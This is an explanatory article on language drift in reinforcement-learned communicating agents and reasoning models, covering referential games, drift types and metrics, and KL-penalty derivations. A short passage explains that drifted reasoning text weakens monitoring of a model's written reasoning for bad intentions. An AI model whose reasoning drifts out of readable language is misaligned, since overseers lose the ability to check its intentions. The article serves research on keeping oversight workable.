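# Keeping reinforcement-learned communication close to common language: KL penalties and training in populations

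## Why do agents rewarded for a task stop using ordinary language?

Language drift happens when an artificial agent's messages move away from the human language it first learned. It can appear when a model is trained in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict text that people wrote, and so acquires their vocabulary, grammar and usual meanings. During fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, it produces its own text and receives a numerical reward when that text leads to success at a task, such as closing a deal or identifying an image. The wording affects the reward only through the outcome. Researchers noticed the problem around 2017 in small networks that played language games in pairs, and it has returned in today's large models. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies it in the written reasoning of models trained by reinforcement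 learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a method in which the reward depends only on a correct final answer.

### The game and the learning rule

Much of the early work used some form of referential game, which *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) traces to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. A speaker sees a target, such as a picture of a pencil, and sends a message. A listener sees the pencil among other pictures, called distractors, and must pick it out using only the message. Both agents receive the same reward, for instance 1 for the right picture and 0 for a wrong one. In other versions, the listener must reconstruct the target or may ask questions before choosing.

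When the agents have had pretraining, they enter the game with a human language already in place, and fine-tuning then adjusts them. A common method is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. For the speaker it follows this gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,R\;\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m\mid x)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the speaker's adjustable parameters and $J(\theta)$ for its average reward. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ gives the direction in which changing the parameters raises a quantity fastest. In each round, the speaker sees an object $x$, draws a message $m$ with probability $\pi_\theta(m\mid x)$, and receives a reward $R$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over rounds, which a program estimates by playing a batch.

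A message that preceded a high reward becomes more likely, and one that preceded a penalty becomes less likely. Many implementations first subtract the average reward from $R$, so that only better-than-usual rounds make a message more likely. Nothing in the expression refers to English. Because $R$ multiplies the whole message, a misused noun in a successful message becomes more likely along with the other words.

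### Two objects and two words

A game might have two objects, a cup and a key, and two words, "cup" and "key". In the English code each word names its usual object, while in the swapped code "key" names the cup and "cup" names the key.

| Speaker's code | Listener's code | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| English | English | 1 |
| Swapped | Swapped | 1 |
| Swapped | English | 0 |
| English | Swapped | 0 |

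Reward alone doesn't favor English over the swapped code, because two agents that share either code succeed every time. But a person who joins the game as a listener uses the English code, so they pick the wrong object in every round with a speaker that uses the swapped one, even though that speaker had a perfect record in training.

In *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, Freeborn (2025) calls the two successful pairings signalling systems and uses urns to describe the learning. The speaker has an urn for each object, with balls that stand for words, and the listener has an urn for each word, with balls that stand for choices. After each success, both add another ball of the kind they just drew. For agents that begin with no language, such a process eventually reaches a one-to-one code, according to a proof by Argiento and colleagues cited in *Reinforcement learning in signaling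 game* (2011), and chance determines which of the two codes it reaches.

In a game this small, agents with decent pretraining are fairly unlikely to abandon English. Let $p$ be the probability that the speaker uses the English word, and $q$ the probability that the listener takes a word in its English sense. The expected reward is $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$, and its slope in $p$ is $2q-1$. Agents that start at $p=q=0.9$ have an expected reward of 0.82, and the slope is positive, so training on reward pushes them further towards English. To reach the swapped code, they would have to cross a point where the expected reward is only 0.5.

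Spare words remove that safety. Suppose the game has a third word, "flute", which it does not need, and the listener comes to pick the cup on hearing "flute" as well. The speaker can then shift from "cup" to "flute" in steps of any size and still earn full reward. In the urn picture, both words succeed equally often, and each success makes the word just drawn more likely to be drawn again, so chance early draws largely determine the final proportion. A real pretrained agent has thousands of words and needs rather few of them for its task.

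Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, found a similar abundance of codes in a larger game with 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style. One agent had to find out two attributes of a hidden object by questioning another agent that could see it. Neither had any pretraining, so the experiment concerns the invention of a code rather than drift from one, but it shows what kind of code reward produces when nothing else constrains the agents. They always reached perfect accuracy on the objects they trained on. With 64 symbols each, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pairs of symbols, a code that worked for only 25.6% of objects outside the training set. With three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per attribute and one per value, the figure was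 38.5%. The code was still not compositional, because its symbols had no consistent meanings that could be combined to describe an object. Symbols acquired such meanings only after the researchers cut the answering agent to four symbols and erased its memory between rounds, and accuracy on new objects then rose to 74.4%. A compositional code had been among the best solutions all along, but it earned no more reward on the training objects than the others did.

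### Routes away from a pretrained language

A pretrained agent can stop using English by drifting among codes that earn the same reward, by switching to a code that earns more, or by adapting to one partner's habits.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) gives an example of drift that did not affect reward in a translation game. One agent translated French image captions into English, a second translated that English into German, and the reward depended only on the German. In one run, the first agent wrote "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 test captions whose human English version contained "child", although no training text used the word that way. In the examples the paper prints, the German still has "Kind", so the new label did not lower the agents' reward.

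Other changes do help agents earn reward, such as dropping words that the listener in a particular game doesn't need. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) cites an earlier case in which "is it a cat?" shrank to "is cat?". Lee and colleagues found that their fine-tuned speaker underused the most common English words, possibly because such words do little to tell one caption from another. But drift makes language efficient only by the measure the reward uses, so messages can also get longer. The speaker in Lee and colleagues' game had no incentive to stop, and its messages grew very long as it repeated the same word. The researchers therefore capped each message at the length of the French source, but the speaker still produced strings such as "table table table table".

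Freezing the speaker helps show how much agents gain from a new code. Lee and colleagues measured the speaker's English and the listener's German with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. Their pretrained pair scored 16.30 on the German. Training only the listener raised this to 22.37 and left the English unchanged. Training both raised it to 24.51, but the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. Roughly three quarters of the improvement in German therefore required no change in the speaker. Lu and colleagues ran a similar game with a different way of passing the listener's error back to the speaker, and found a larger contribution from the speaker. Scores improved by 5.3 points with a frozen speaker and by 11.3 when both agents adapted.

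Even these differences overstate the value of a private code. The agents had learned translation from TED talks, but the game used image captions, so a speaker that merely became better at captions would also have scored higher. Lee and colleagues obtained their best German score, 28.08, from speakers that an additional reward kept much closer to English, so the drifted code was worse even at the task it was rewarded for.

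Co-adaptation can make a pair of agents seem better at communicating than they are. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that the loss in such games, the quantity that training tries to lower, splits into two parts. The information term reaches zero when each message refers to a single object. The co-adaptation term measures the gap between how the listener interprets messages and the best possible interpretation of that speaker. The listener can reduce only this gap, but the speaker can reduce both terms, so it gains by moving towards whatever its current listener already understands, including that listener's quirks. Neither term involves a human listener, and both stay the same if two words are swapped for both agents. In the paper's experiments, agents that started without a language often came to agree on the training objects but not on others.

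*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) is one of the first reports of agents drifting away from English after learning it. Researchers at Facebook AI Research collected 5,808 dialogues in which two people, each with private values for the items, divided books, hats and balls. They trained a network to imitate the dialogues, then improved it with REINFORCE by having it bargain with a frozen copy of the imitating network. They froze the partner because, as they mention in passing, "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". As a further precaution, they followed every four reinforcement updates with one update on human dialogue.

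With those safeguards, the agent's language changed little. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts human messages better, rose from 5.47 to 5.86 on test dialogues, and Lewis and colleagues note that the rise could reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than worse language. But the agent had adapted to its partner, and its gains did not carry over to people. Its average score rose from 5.4 to 7.1 out of 10 against the frozen network, but fell from 4.7 to 4.3 against people, counting failed negotiations as zero. The share of negotiations with people that ended in agreement fell from 76.5% to 67.3%. Agents trained for reward tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people, who walked away.

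Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) showed in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that joint training does not always end in a private language. They built a game in which one agent questions another about an unseen photograph and then tries to identify it. In a toy version without pretraining, the agents invented a code, using X to ask about colour, Y for shape and Z for style. For real photographs, they first trained both agents on human dialogues and then gradually introduced reinforcement. At the start, nine of the ten exchanges in each dialogue still used human examples, and that number fell by one with every pass through the data.

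These agents adapted to each other, with the questioner shifting towards questions its partner answered well, but people could still follow their dialogues. Given a dialogue and 16 candidate images, human judges placed the right image at an average rank of 2.73 after reinforcement, compared with 3.70 before. The test measures whether a dialogue identifies an image, so it would miss a modest loss of grammar, but the result rules out a code that only the agents could read. The slow transition from human data is a likely reason the dialogues stayed understandable, though the study did not isolate its effect.

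A more general weakness of neural networks, catastrophic forgetting, underlies all these routes. Training on a new task overwrites what a network learned from an old one, because both depend on the same parameters. Lu and colleagues argue that drift is a case of it, since the agent must keep its knowledge of language while it learns to use language for a goal. Sullivan and Koller draw the same comparison for reasoning models. Forgetting explains why an agent can lose its English once it no longer trains on human text, but not what replaces that English. A network that had merely forgotten would confuse its partner as much as it confuses people, whereas in drift the partner still understands it.

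### What people lose

One practical reason to make agents exchange words, according to Das and colleagues, is that people can read the logs and take the place of either agent. Drift undoes both advantages. An agent that has learned to say "punk" for "child" will mislead the person it is supposed to help, and the problem won't show up in its score with its training partner.

The same two concerns apply to current systems. Sullivan and Koller describe users who circulate instructions and "translators" to turn the idiosyncratic prose of language models back into plain English. They consider the loss of oversight more serious. Developers hope to detect bad intentions by monitoring a model's written reasoning, which works only while the text means what it appears to mean. Having a second model read the reasoning may not help much. In their experiments on small models, two of the three model types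 drifted under RLVR. For each of these two types, models trained in separate runs from the same starting point and on the same data had more trouble following one another's reasoning than models trained on human-written solutions did. The example of the cup and the key would lead one to expect this, since a reward that is the same for different codes does not push separate runs toward the same one.

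KL penalties and community regularisation address different parts of the problem. A KL penalty lowers an agent's score as its output distribution moves away from that of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This discourages departures from the original language even when they don't affect the task reward. Community regularisation trains each agent with several partners, so a private code that only one of them understands is no longer a good way to earn reward.

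## What kinds of drift are there, and how is each measured?

A drifted message may be ungrammatical, grammatical but wrong, or grammatical and true but misleading to a person. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) called these structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. Its examples come from a referential game with cartoon scenes of two children, Mike and Jenny. The speaker had learned from human captions, and each round used two images.

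Structural drift is a loss of fluency or grammar. After training on reward, one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Semantic drift is the use of words for things they do not literally describe. Another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree", which is good English but uses "tree" for the ground. The use of "punk" for "child" in the translation game of Lee and colleagues is also semantic drift.

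Pragmatic drift occurs when a trained partner and a person interpret the same message differently. In one round, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat", which was true of both images. A person could only guess, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the two agents had given the sentence a narrower meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow, or even that the target image had darker pixels.

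### Nobody can compute "human language"

To measure drift, researchers need something to compare the messages with. The ideal would be the probability that a person would write each possible text in each situation. Sullivan and Koller define drift as distance from exactly that:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{(HL)}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $\pi$ is the model's distribution over texts, and $P^{(HL)}$ is the human one. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. Nobody can compute $P^{(HL)}$, and Sullivan and Koller treat it as an unknown fixed point.

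Every drift score therefore relies on a stand-in for human language, such as a language model trained on some body of text, a few human captions, or a listener network. Sullivan and Koller used three small chat models. They acknowledge that these models have themselves drifted by unknown amounts, but argue that all three are very unlikely to have drifted in the same way, so their average roughly approximates human language. Averaging reduces the effect of quirks that differ between the models, but it would preserve any habit that all three picked up from similar training data.

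The direction of the comparison also matters. The definition above depends on how probable human text is under the agent. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues measured something close to this when they reported how well their negotiating agent still predicted human dialogue. Most of the scores below depend instead on how probable the agent's messages are under a model of human text. The two kinds of measure can disagree badly. A speaker that described every picture as "a man is standing outside" would look fluent, but by the definition above it would have drifted a long way, because it would give almost no probability to the other things people write.

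### The translation game

Lee and colleagues chose translation because it lets a researcher check the message itself. They used about 30,000 images, each with the same caption in English, French and German. The first agent translated the French into English, and its reward was the log-probability that the second agent, reading that English, gave to the human German caption. The second agent learned by ordinary supervised training on the German. Neither agent saw the human English captions during the game, so the researchers could use them to score the first agent's English.

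They scored both languages with BLEU, which compares a translation with a human one by counting shared sequences of words:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=100\cdot \mathrm{BP}\cdot\left(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4\right)^{1/4}$$

$p_1$ is the share of single words in the output that also occur in the human version, $p_2$ is the share of two-word sequences, and so on up to four. BP is a penalty for output that is shorter than the human version. In practice the counts cover a whole test set, but suppose there is only one human caption, "a child sitting on a rock formation", and the agent writes "a punk sitting on a rock formation". Six of the seven words match, as do four of the six two-word sequences, three of the five three-word sequences and two of the four four-word sequences, so the score is 64. If the agent writes "a kid sitting on a rock formation", the score is also 64, because BLEU penalises a harmless synonym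 as much as a misused noun. A drop in BLEU shows that the English has moved away from the human captions, but not whether its form or meaning has got worse.

Lee and colleagues then added two further terms to the first agent's reward:

$$R=\log p_B(\mathrm{De}\mid \mathrm{En})+\beta_{LM}\log p_{LM}(\mathrm{En})+\beta_G\log p_G(\mathrm{Img}\mid \mathrm{En})$$

The first term is the original reward for German. The second comes from a separate language model and is higher when the message is more probable as English. The third, which the researchers call grounding, comes from a model that matches captions to images and is higher when the message fits the picture that the caption describes. The coefficients $\beta_{LM}$ and $\beta_G$ weight the second and third terms.

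They trained a separate language model on each of three datasets: Wikipedia articles from WikiText103, image captions from MS COCO, and image captions from Flickr30k. They trained a fourth on all three. The scores for the trained pairs are averages over three runs.

| Reward | English BLEU | German BLEU | English BLEU with grounding | German BLEU with grounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained agents) | 27.18 | 16.30 | – | – |
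| German only | 12.38 | 24.51 | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| German + WikiText103 model | 21.63 | 26.88 | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| German + MS COCO model | 25.05 | 27.66 | 26.24 | 27.86 |
| German + Flickr30k model | 24.85 | 27.60 | 25.99 | 27.82 |
| German + model of all three | 23.60 | 27.67 | 24.75 | 28.08 |

The language-model reward improved the English most. Even the Wikipedia model recovered over 9 of the 15 points lost in unconstrained training. Adding grounding gained 2 more points with that model and a little over 1 with the others. Grounding alone did little for the English score, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to BLEU's focus on surface form. No combination restored the original score of 27.18. For comparison, a model of the same size that translated French directly into German scored 30.73 on German.

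The effect of grounding is less certain than the effect of the language model. Lee and colleagues report that grounding had a statistically significant effect in every comparison, but their test compared sentences from a single run of each system. In the Wikipedia arm with grounding, English scores had a standard deviation of 1.91 across runs, about as large as the gain from grounding. The improvement in English with all four language models is more persuasive evidence.

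The recovered points may also overstate how much of the original English survived. A speaker pretrained on TED talks could gain some of those points just by picking up the style of captions, which a language model trained on captions rewards.

### Why likelihood protects form more than meaning

The language model in this game did not receive the picture or the French sentence, so its score for "a man in a jacket" is the same whether the picture shows a man, a woman or a dog. It can penalise broken grammar, which is improbable in any context, but it does not penalise a fluent sentence for being false.

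One of Lee and colleagues' examples uses a picture of an old man in a black jacket. The unconstrained speaker wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table", then repeated "table" several times. With the language-model reward, it wrote "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is much better English but omits the jacket's colour. When the researchers added grounding, the speaker included the colour again.

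Word counts on held-out TED sentences show the same pattern. The researchers measured how often the speaker produced a word that the human English contained. Adding the language-model reward raised this rate from 57% to 72% for determiners, such as "the", and from 22% to 55% for "to". The rate barely changed for nouns (38% to 39%) and verbs (17% to 18%), and it fell for adjectives (32% to 21%). With grounding added as well, it reached 43% for nouns, 26% for verbs and 33% for adjectives.

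The choice of training text mattered because a language model gives high probability to English that resembles the text it was trained on. Speakers trained with a language-model reward used far too many quotation marks, which are common in the text that language models usually learn from but rare in captions. The caption-trained models recovered over 3 points more English BLEU than the Wikipedia model did. Combining all three sources didn't help. The model trained on them did slightly worse than either caption model, though the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

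Likelihood is also the usual measure of structural drift. Lazaridou and colleagues used $\log p(m)$, the log-probability of a message $m$ under a language model that has no access to the image. This total falls as messages get longer, so researchers often use perplexity, which averages over the $T$ words of a message:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(m)=p(m)^{-1/T}$$

Lower perplexity means more probable text. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) points out that a sentence can be fluent and have the wrong meaning, so perplexity should only support other measures. In the translation game, a researcher relying on perplexity would have chosen the wrong agent. Speakers with only the language-model reward produced slightly more probable messages than speakers that also had grounding, but their messages were further from the human English.

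Perplexity is an unreliable measure even of fluency. In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (2020), 146 crowdworkers rated 100 sentences. Ratings rose with likelihood up to a point and then fell, so the most probable sentences were surprisingly poor. Repetition is one reason. When *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) appended copies of a text's last four words to it, a GPT-style model gave the phrase a higher probability with each repeat. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) found the lowest perplexity in one repetitive passage and one very simple one, and the highest in a well-formed sentence that used "carrot" in an unusual way. How much this matters depends on the scoring model. The small network that Lazaridou and colleagues used gave by far the worst score to their speaker that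 endlessly repeated "camping".

### Scoring what a message means

To measure semantic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues replaced $\log p(m)$ with $\log p(m\mid i)$, the log-probability of the message under a captioning model that also receives the target image $i$. A false description should score worse than a true one. But a captioning model also learns what captions look like, so bad grammar lowers this score too. In their results, the two measures ranked nine speakers in exactly the same order, so there is little sign that the second measured anything the first did not.

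They also measured how much each message overlapped with the captions that people had written for the image, counting either single words, excluding common ones such as "the", or three-word sequences. They tested whether each measure predicted when a human listener would choose the right image. The simplest measure, single-word overlap, predicted this best, succeeding for six of the nine speakers, compared with three for $\log p(m)$ and none for $\log p(m\mid i)$. But it requires human descriptions of every image, and it counts a synonym, or a true detail that no caption mentions, as an error.

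Lu and colleagues measured meaning in the translation game by retrieval. A pretrained model received the English message and had to pick the right image from among 19 others. When they trained the agents without constraints, retrieval, likelihood and English BLEU all got worse. But with seeded iterated learning, in which an agent repeatedly imitates a task-trained copy of itself, likelihood improved by 11% while retrieval stayed level, so the measures don't always change together. Retrieval can succeed despite a good deal of drift, since "a punk sitting on a rock" may still be enough to find the only picture with a rock.

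Researchers can measure drift exactly in an invented language because, unlike in English, each meaning has one correct word. In a toy game, Lu and colleagues gave objects five properties with five possible values each, and assigned one word to each of the 25 values. They could then calculate the share of words that a speaker used correctly. After training on the task alone, the agents' success rate at reconstructing objects was higher than this share, so the listener must have recovered some properties from the wrong words.

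### Changing the partner

None of these scores would detect the problem with "Mike has a hat", because the sentence is fluent and true and the scores don't depend on the other image in the game. To detect pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues subtracted the success rate of human listeners from that of the listener trained with the speaker. Even when their speaker could only choose among captions written by people, this gap ranged from −4 to +8 percentage points, depending on how much of the two networks they trained.

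The negative value shows a weakness of the measure. People may be better than a small network at matching captions to pictures, and this advantage can hide a private convention. Careless human players, on the other hand, would produce a gap without any drift. Human trials are also too slow to repeat at every step of training. Lazaridou and colleagues collected 400 judgements per speaker. As a faster substitute, they used a listener that was trained on human captions and then kept fixed. Its success predicted human success, unlike that of the jointly trained listener.

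Drift can also occur entirely in the listener. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied a strategy game in which an instructor gives orders and an executor carries them out by controlling an army. The instructor could only choose from the 500 most frequent instructions in a set written by people, so its messages were always well formed. The researchers sampled orders to build a particular type of unit and recorded what the executor built. After joint training, some executors answered an order for swordsmen by building spearmen, which are slightly stronger in the game. The probability of building the wrong unit, which is at most 1 for each type ordered, came to 2.98 when added up over all types. Jacob and colleagues call this semantic drift, but it fits the definition of pragmatic drift equally well, because the partner's interpretation has moved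 away from the human one. An executor that had learned its orders badly would also build the wrong units, so the figure is most useful for comparing executors.

They also paired the executor with a new instructor. The executor won 65.7% of games with the instructor it had trained with and 48.4% with one that had only imitated people. Some of that drop is probably due to worse strategy rather than misunderstanding, because the imitating instructor had never trained to win, so the researchers also tried instructors that had trained for reward on other versions of the game.

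Cross-play, in which agents play with partners from separate training runs, needs no human data. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, explain the idea with a game in which two players earn a point if they choose the same one of ten identical levers. A pair that trains together settles on one lever and always succeeds, but an agent playing with a partner from another run has an expected score of only 0.1. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (2018) found the same problem with language in a speaker–listener game with at least 6,840 incompatible codes, where pairs did well if they had trained together but quite poorly if they had trained apart.

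Low cross-play scores are good evidence of private conventions, but high scores are weaker evidence that people would understand the agents. If one lever gives a reward of 0.9 and the other nine give 1, agents trained with Hu and colleagues' method all choose the 0.9 lever, so they coordinate perfectly with agents they weren't trained with. They agree because they share a learning rule and can all identify the same lever. Language agents might all leave out "a" and "the" for the same reason, and cross-play would not detect the problem.

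### Legibility to outside readers

The reasoning text of a language model usually has no separate listener, because the model that writes it also uses it to reach an answer. Researchers therefore test its legibility on an outside reader, but they disagree about what counts as legible. Some ask people whether they can follow the reasoning, while others ask an AI judge to look for meaningless passages. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested whether weaker models could use the reasoning. They took 84,396 pieces of reasoning written by 12 models, cut each one off at successive points, gave each opening part to a weaker model, and recorded how often it could finish the problem correctly.

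A low score on this test doesn't necessarily mean drift. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12 models, had the second-lowest score, yet its reasoning was concise and free of repetition. A weak reader may fail because the text leaves out steps that a strong model doesn't need, even if every sentence is plain English.

A high score can also mislead, because the reader may find the answer already written in the text or solve the problem itself. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) reports both on competition mathematics. Readers that had to answer at once were usually right only after the text had given the final answer, whereas readers that could continue reasoning often succeeded earlier. Roytburg and colleagues removed every part in which the answer had already appeared, and the ranking of the 12 models stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84. Sullivan and Koller instead hide the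 question from the reader and count how often the reader guesses the model's final answer, whether or not that answer is correct. Without the question, the reader can't easily solve the problem itself, but it can still copy an answer already stated in the text.

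## How does a KL penalty hold a model near its reference?

A KL penalty lowers an agent's reward as it moves away from its reference model, the frozen copy of the pretrained model. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) used one to train networks that compose melodies and design drug-like molecules. They took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory in which an agent seeks reward but is penalized for departing from a prior policy (a given rule for choosing actions). Earlier KL control algorithms had used a uniform policy or the agent's own policy from the previous round as the prior, but Jaques and colleagues used a network trained on real examples. They did not trust hand-written rewards, such as rules of music theory, to define a good melody, so they wanted the agent to keep most of what it had learned from data.

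*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) added a KL penalty to a referential game. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) then applied one to GPT-2, an early large language model, and the penalty became a standard part of training on human judgements.

### The objective and its optimum

Given an input $x$, the agent sends a message $m$ with probability $\pi(m\mid x)$ and receives a reward $r(x,m)$. Training tries to maximise

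$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\big[r(x,m)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where the divergence is an average over the agent's own messages:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(m\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m\mid x)}\right]$$

Divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The coefficient $\beta$ is the amount of reward subtracted per nat, so at $\beta=0.1$ ten nats of divergence reduce the reward by one point.

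The best possible policy has a simple form. Dropping $x$ for brevity, both terms fit into one sum:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_m \pi(m)\left[r(m)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)}\right]$$

Since $r(m)=\beta\log e^{r(m)/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi)=-\beta\sum_m \pi(m)\log\frac{\pi(m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is almost a probability distribution, but its values do not add up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z$, gives one:

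$$\pi^*(m)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_m\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m)\,e^{r(m)/\beta}$$

Substituting $\pi^*$ leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on the agent. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of states. The optimal agent's probability for each message is the reference probability multiplied by the exponential of reward divided by beta, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one.

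### What a private code costs

Suppose the agent can send three messages. Clear English has a reference probability of 0.6 and earns a reward of 0.7. Vague English has a probability of about 0.4 and earns 0.5. A private code has a probability of one in a million but earns 1.0, because the trained listener understands it perfectly. The formula gives these optimal shares:

| Beta | Clear English | Vague English | Private code |
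|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 35% | 0.0001% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 0.03 | 96% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.02 | 16% | below 0.001% | 84% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001% | below 0.001% | over 99.99% |

At $\beta=0.1$, the three weights are $0.6\,e^{7}\approx 658$, $0.4\,e^{5}\approx 59$ and $10^{-6}e^{10}\approx 0.02$. As the penalty's designers intend, the agent shifts from vague to clear English, which the reference already used, and almost never uses the code. At $\beta=0.02$, the reward term dominates.

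The change between these two results is abrupt. Clear English and the code have equal shares when

$$0.6\,e^{0.7/\beta}=10^{-6}\,e^{1/\beta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta=\frac{1-0.7}{\ln(0.6/10^{-6})}=\frac{0.3}{13.3}\approx 0.023$$

The numerator is the extra reward from using the code, and the denominator is the extra divergence. The divergence grows only logarithmically as the code becomes rarer under the reference, so even extreme rarity gives limited protection. If the reference gave the code a probability of one in a billion, a thousand times lower, the crossover would fall only to about 0.015.

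*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the formula that if the reference gives every option some probability, so does the optimum, and the model therefore cannot collapse onto a single output. This is true, but the probability can be tiny. At $\beta=0.01$, clear English keeps a probability of about six in a hundred million, too low for users to see it in practice.

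The formula protects much better against drift that earns nothing. For any two messages with the same reward, the exponential factors cancel:

$$\frac{\pi^*(m_1)}{\pi^*(m_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m_2)}$$

If the private code earned 0.7, the same as clear English, the optimal agent would prefer clear English by 600,000 to 1 at every positive beta. So in cases like "punk" for "child" in the translation game, even a small penalty breaks the tie in favour of the usual word.

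With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the same argument applies to all successful messages at once. As beta shrinks, the optimum approaches the reference model with its failures removed, and the successful messages keep their original proportions. But a real network may be unable to represent that distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the qualitative prediction that, in this case, training with a very small beta tends towards a few reliable outputs, because any advantage in success rate among the policies the network can represent eventually outweighs closeness to the reference.

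Training may stop before it reaches the optimum. Ziegler and colleagues trained on two million samples, and a reference that produced a code once in a million messages would produce it about twice in that many, on average. An agent may never discover such a code, although it could still approach one through a series of less unusual messages. In a test where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal reward, their models fell well short of it after two million samples, and longer training closed most of the gap.

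### Reward as evidence

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of new evidence. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) takes the reference as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. To make this exact, the paper interprets $e^{r/\beta}$ as the probability that a text is "optimal", which requires rewards of zero or less. Subtracting the same constant from every reward achieves that without changing $\pi^*$.

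In the example, the prior odds are 600,000 to 1 for clear English over the code. At $\beta=0.1$, the difference in reward counts as evidence of 20 to 1 for the code, far too little to outweigh the prior. At $\beta=0.02$, the same difference counts as evidence of 3.3 million to 1, which does outweigh it. By choosing $\beta$, a designer decides how far the reward can overrule human usage.

Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a reward that perfectly captured human preferences would prevent this collapse, because the objective does not reward variety. They add that other methods that minimise a divergence but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning obtain comparable results. They conclude that the divergence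 explains why reinforcement learning with a KL penalty succeeds, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

For language drift, their account explains the form of the penalty better than it predicts what training will do. They acknowledge that it offers little help in choosing settings such as beta. It also doesn't explain why, in training on human feedback, reward has been observed to rise roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence.

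### The cost of each word

A language model produces a message one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The probability of the message is the product of the token probabilities, so the logarithm in the penalty splits into a sum:

$$\log\frac{\pi(m\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m\mid x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{\pi(m_t\mid x,m_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(m_t\mid x,m_{<t})}$$

Here $m_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Suppose that at some point in a caption the reference gives "punk" a probability of 0.0001, while the trained speaker gives it 0.5. That word alone adds $\ln 5000\approx 8.5$ nats to the penalty, which lowers the reward by 0.85 points at $\beta=0.1$. The surrounding words add almost nothing if both models find them equally likely. Unlike the task reward, the penalty is concentrated on the word that changed. When an implementation updates a given word, it can leave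 out the penalties on earlier words, since that word did not affect them.

The summed penalty has a weakness, because the reference scores each token given the text the trained agent has already produced. After an odd beginning, an odd continuation can be quite likely. For example, repetition can raise a phrase's probability, so each further "table" in "table table table" may add less to the penalty than the one before.

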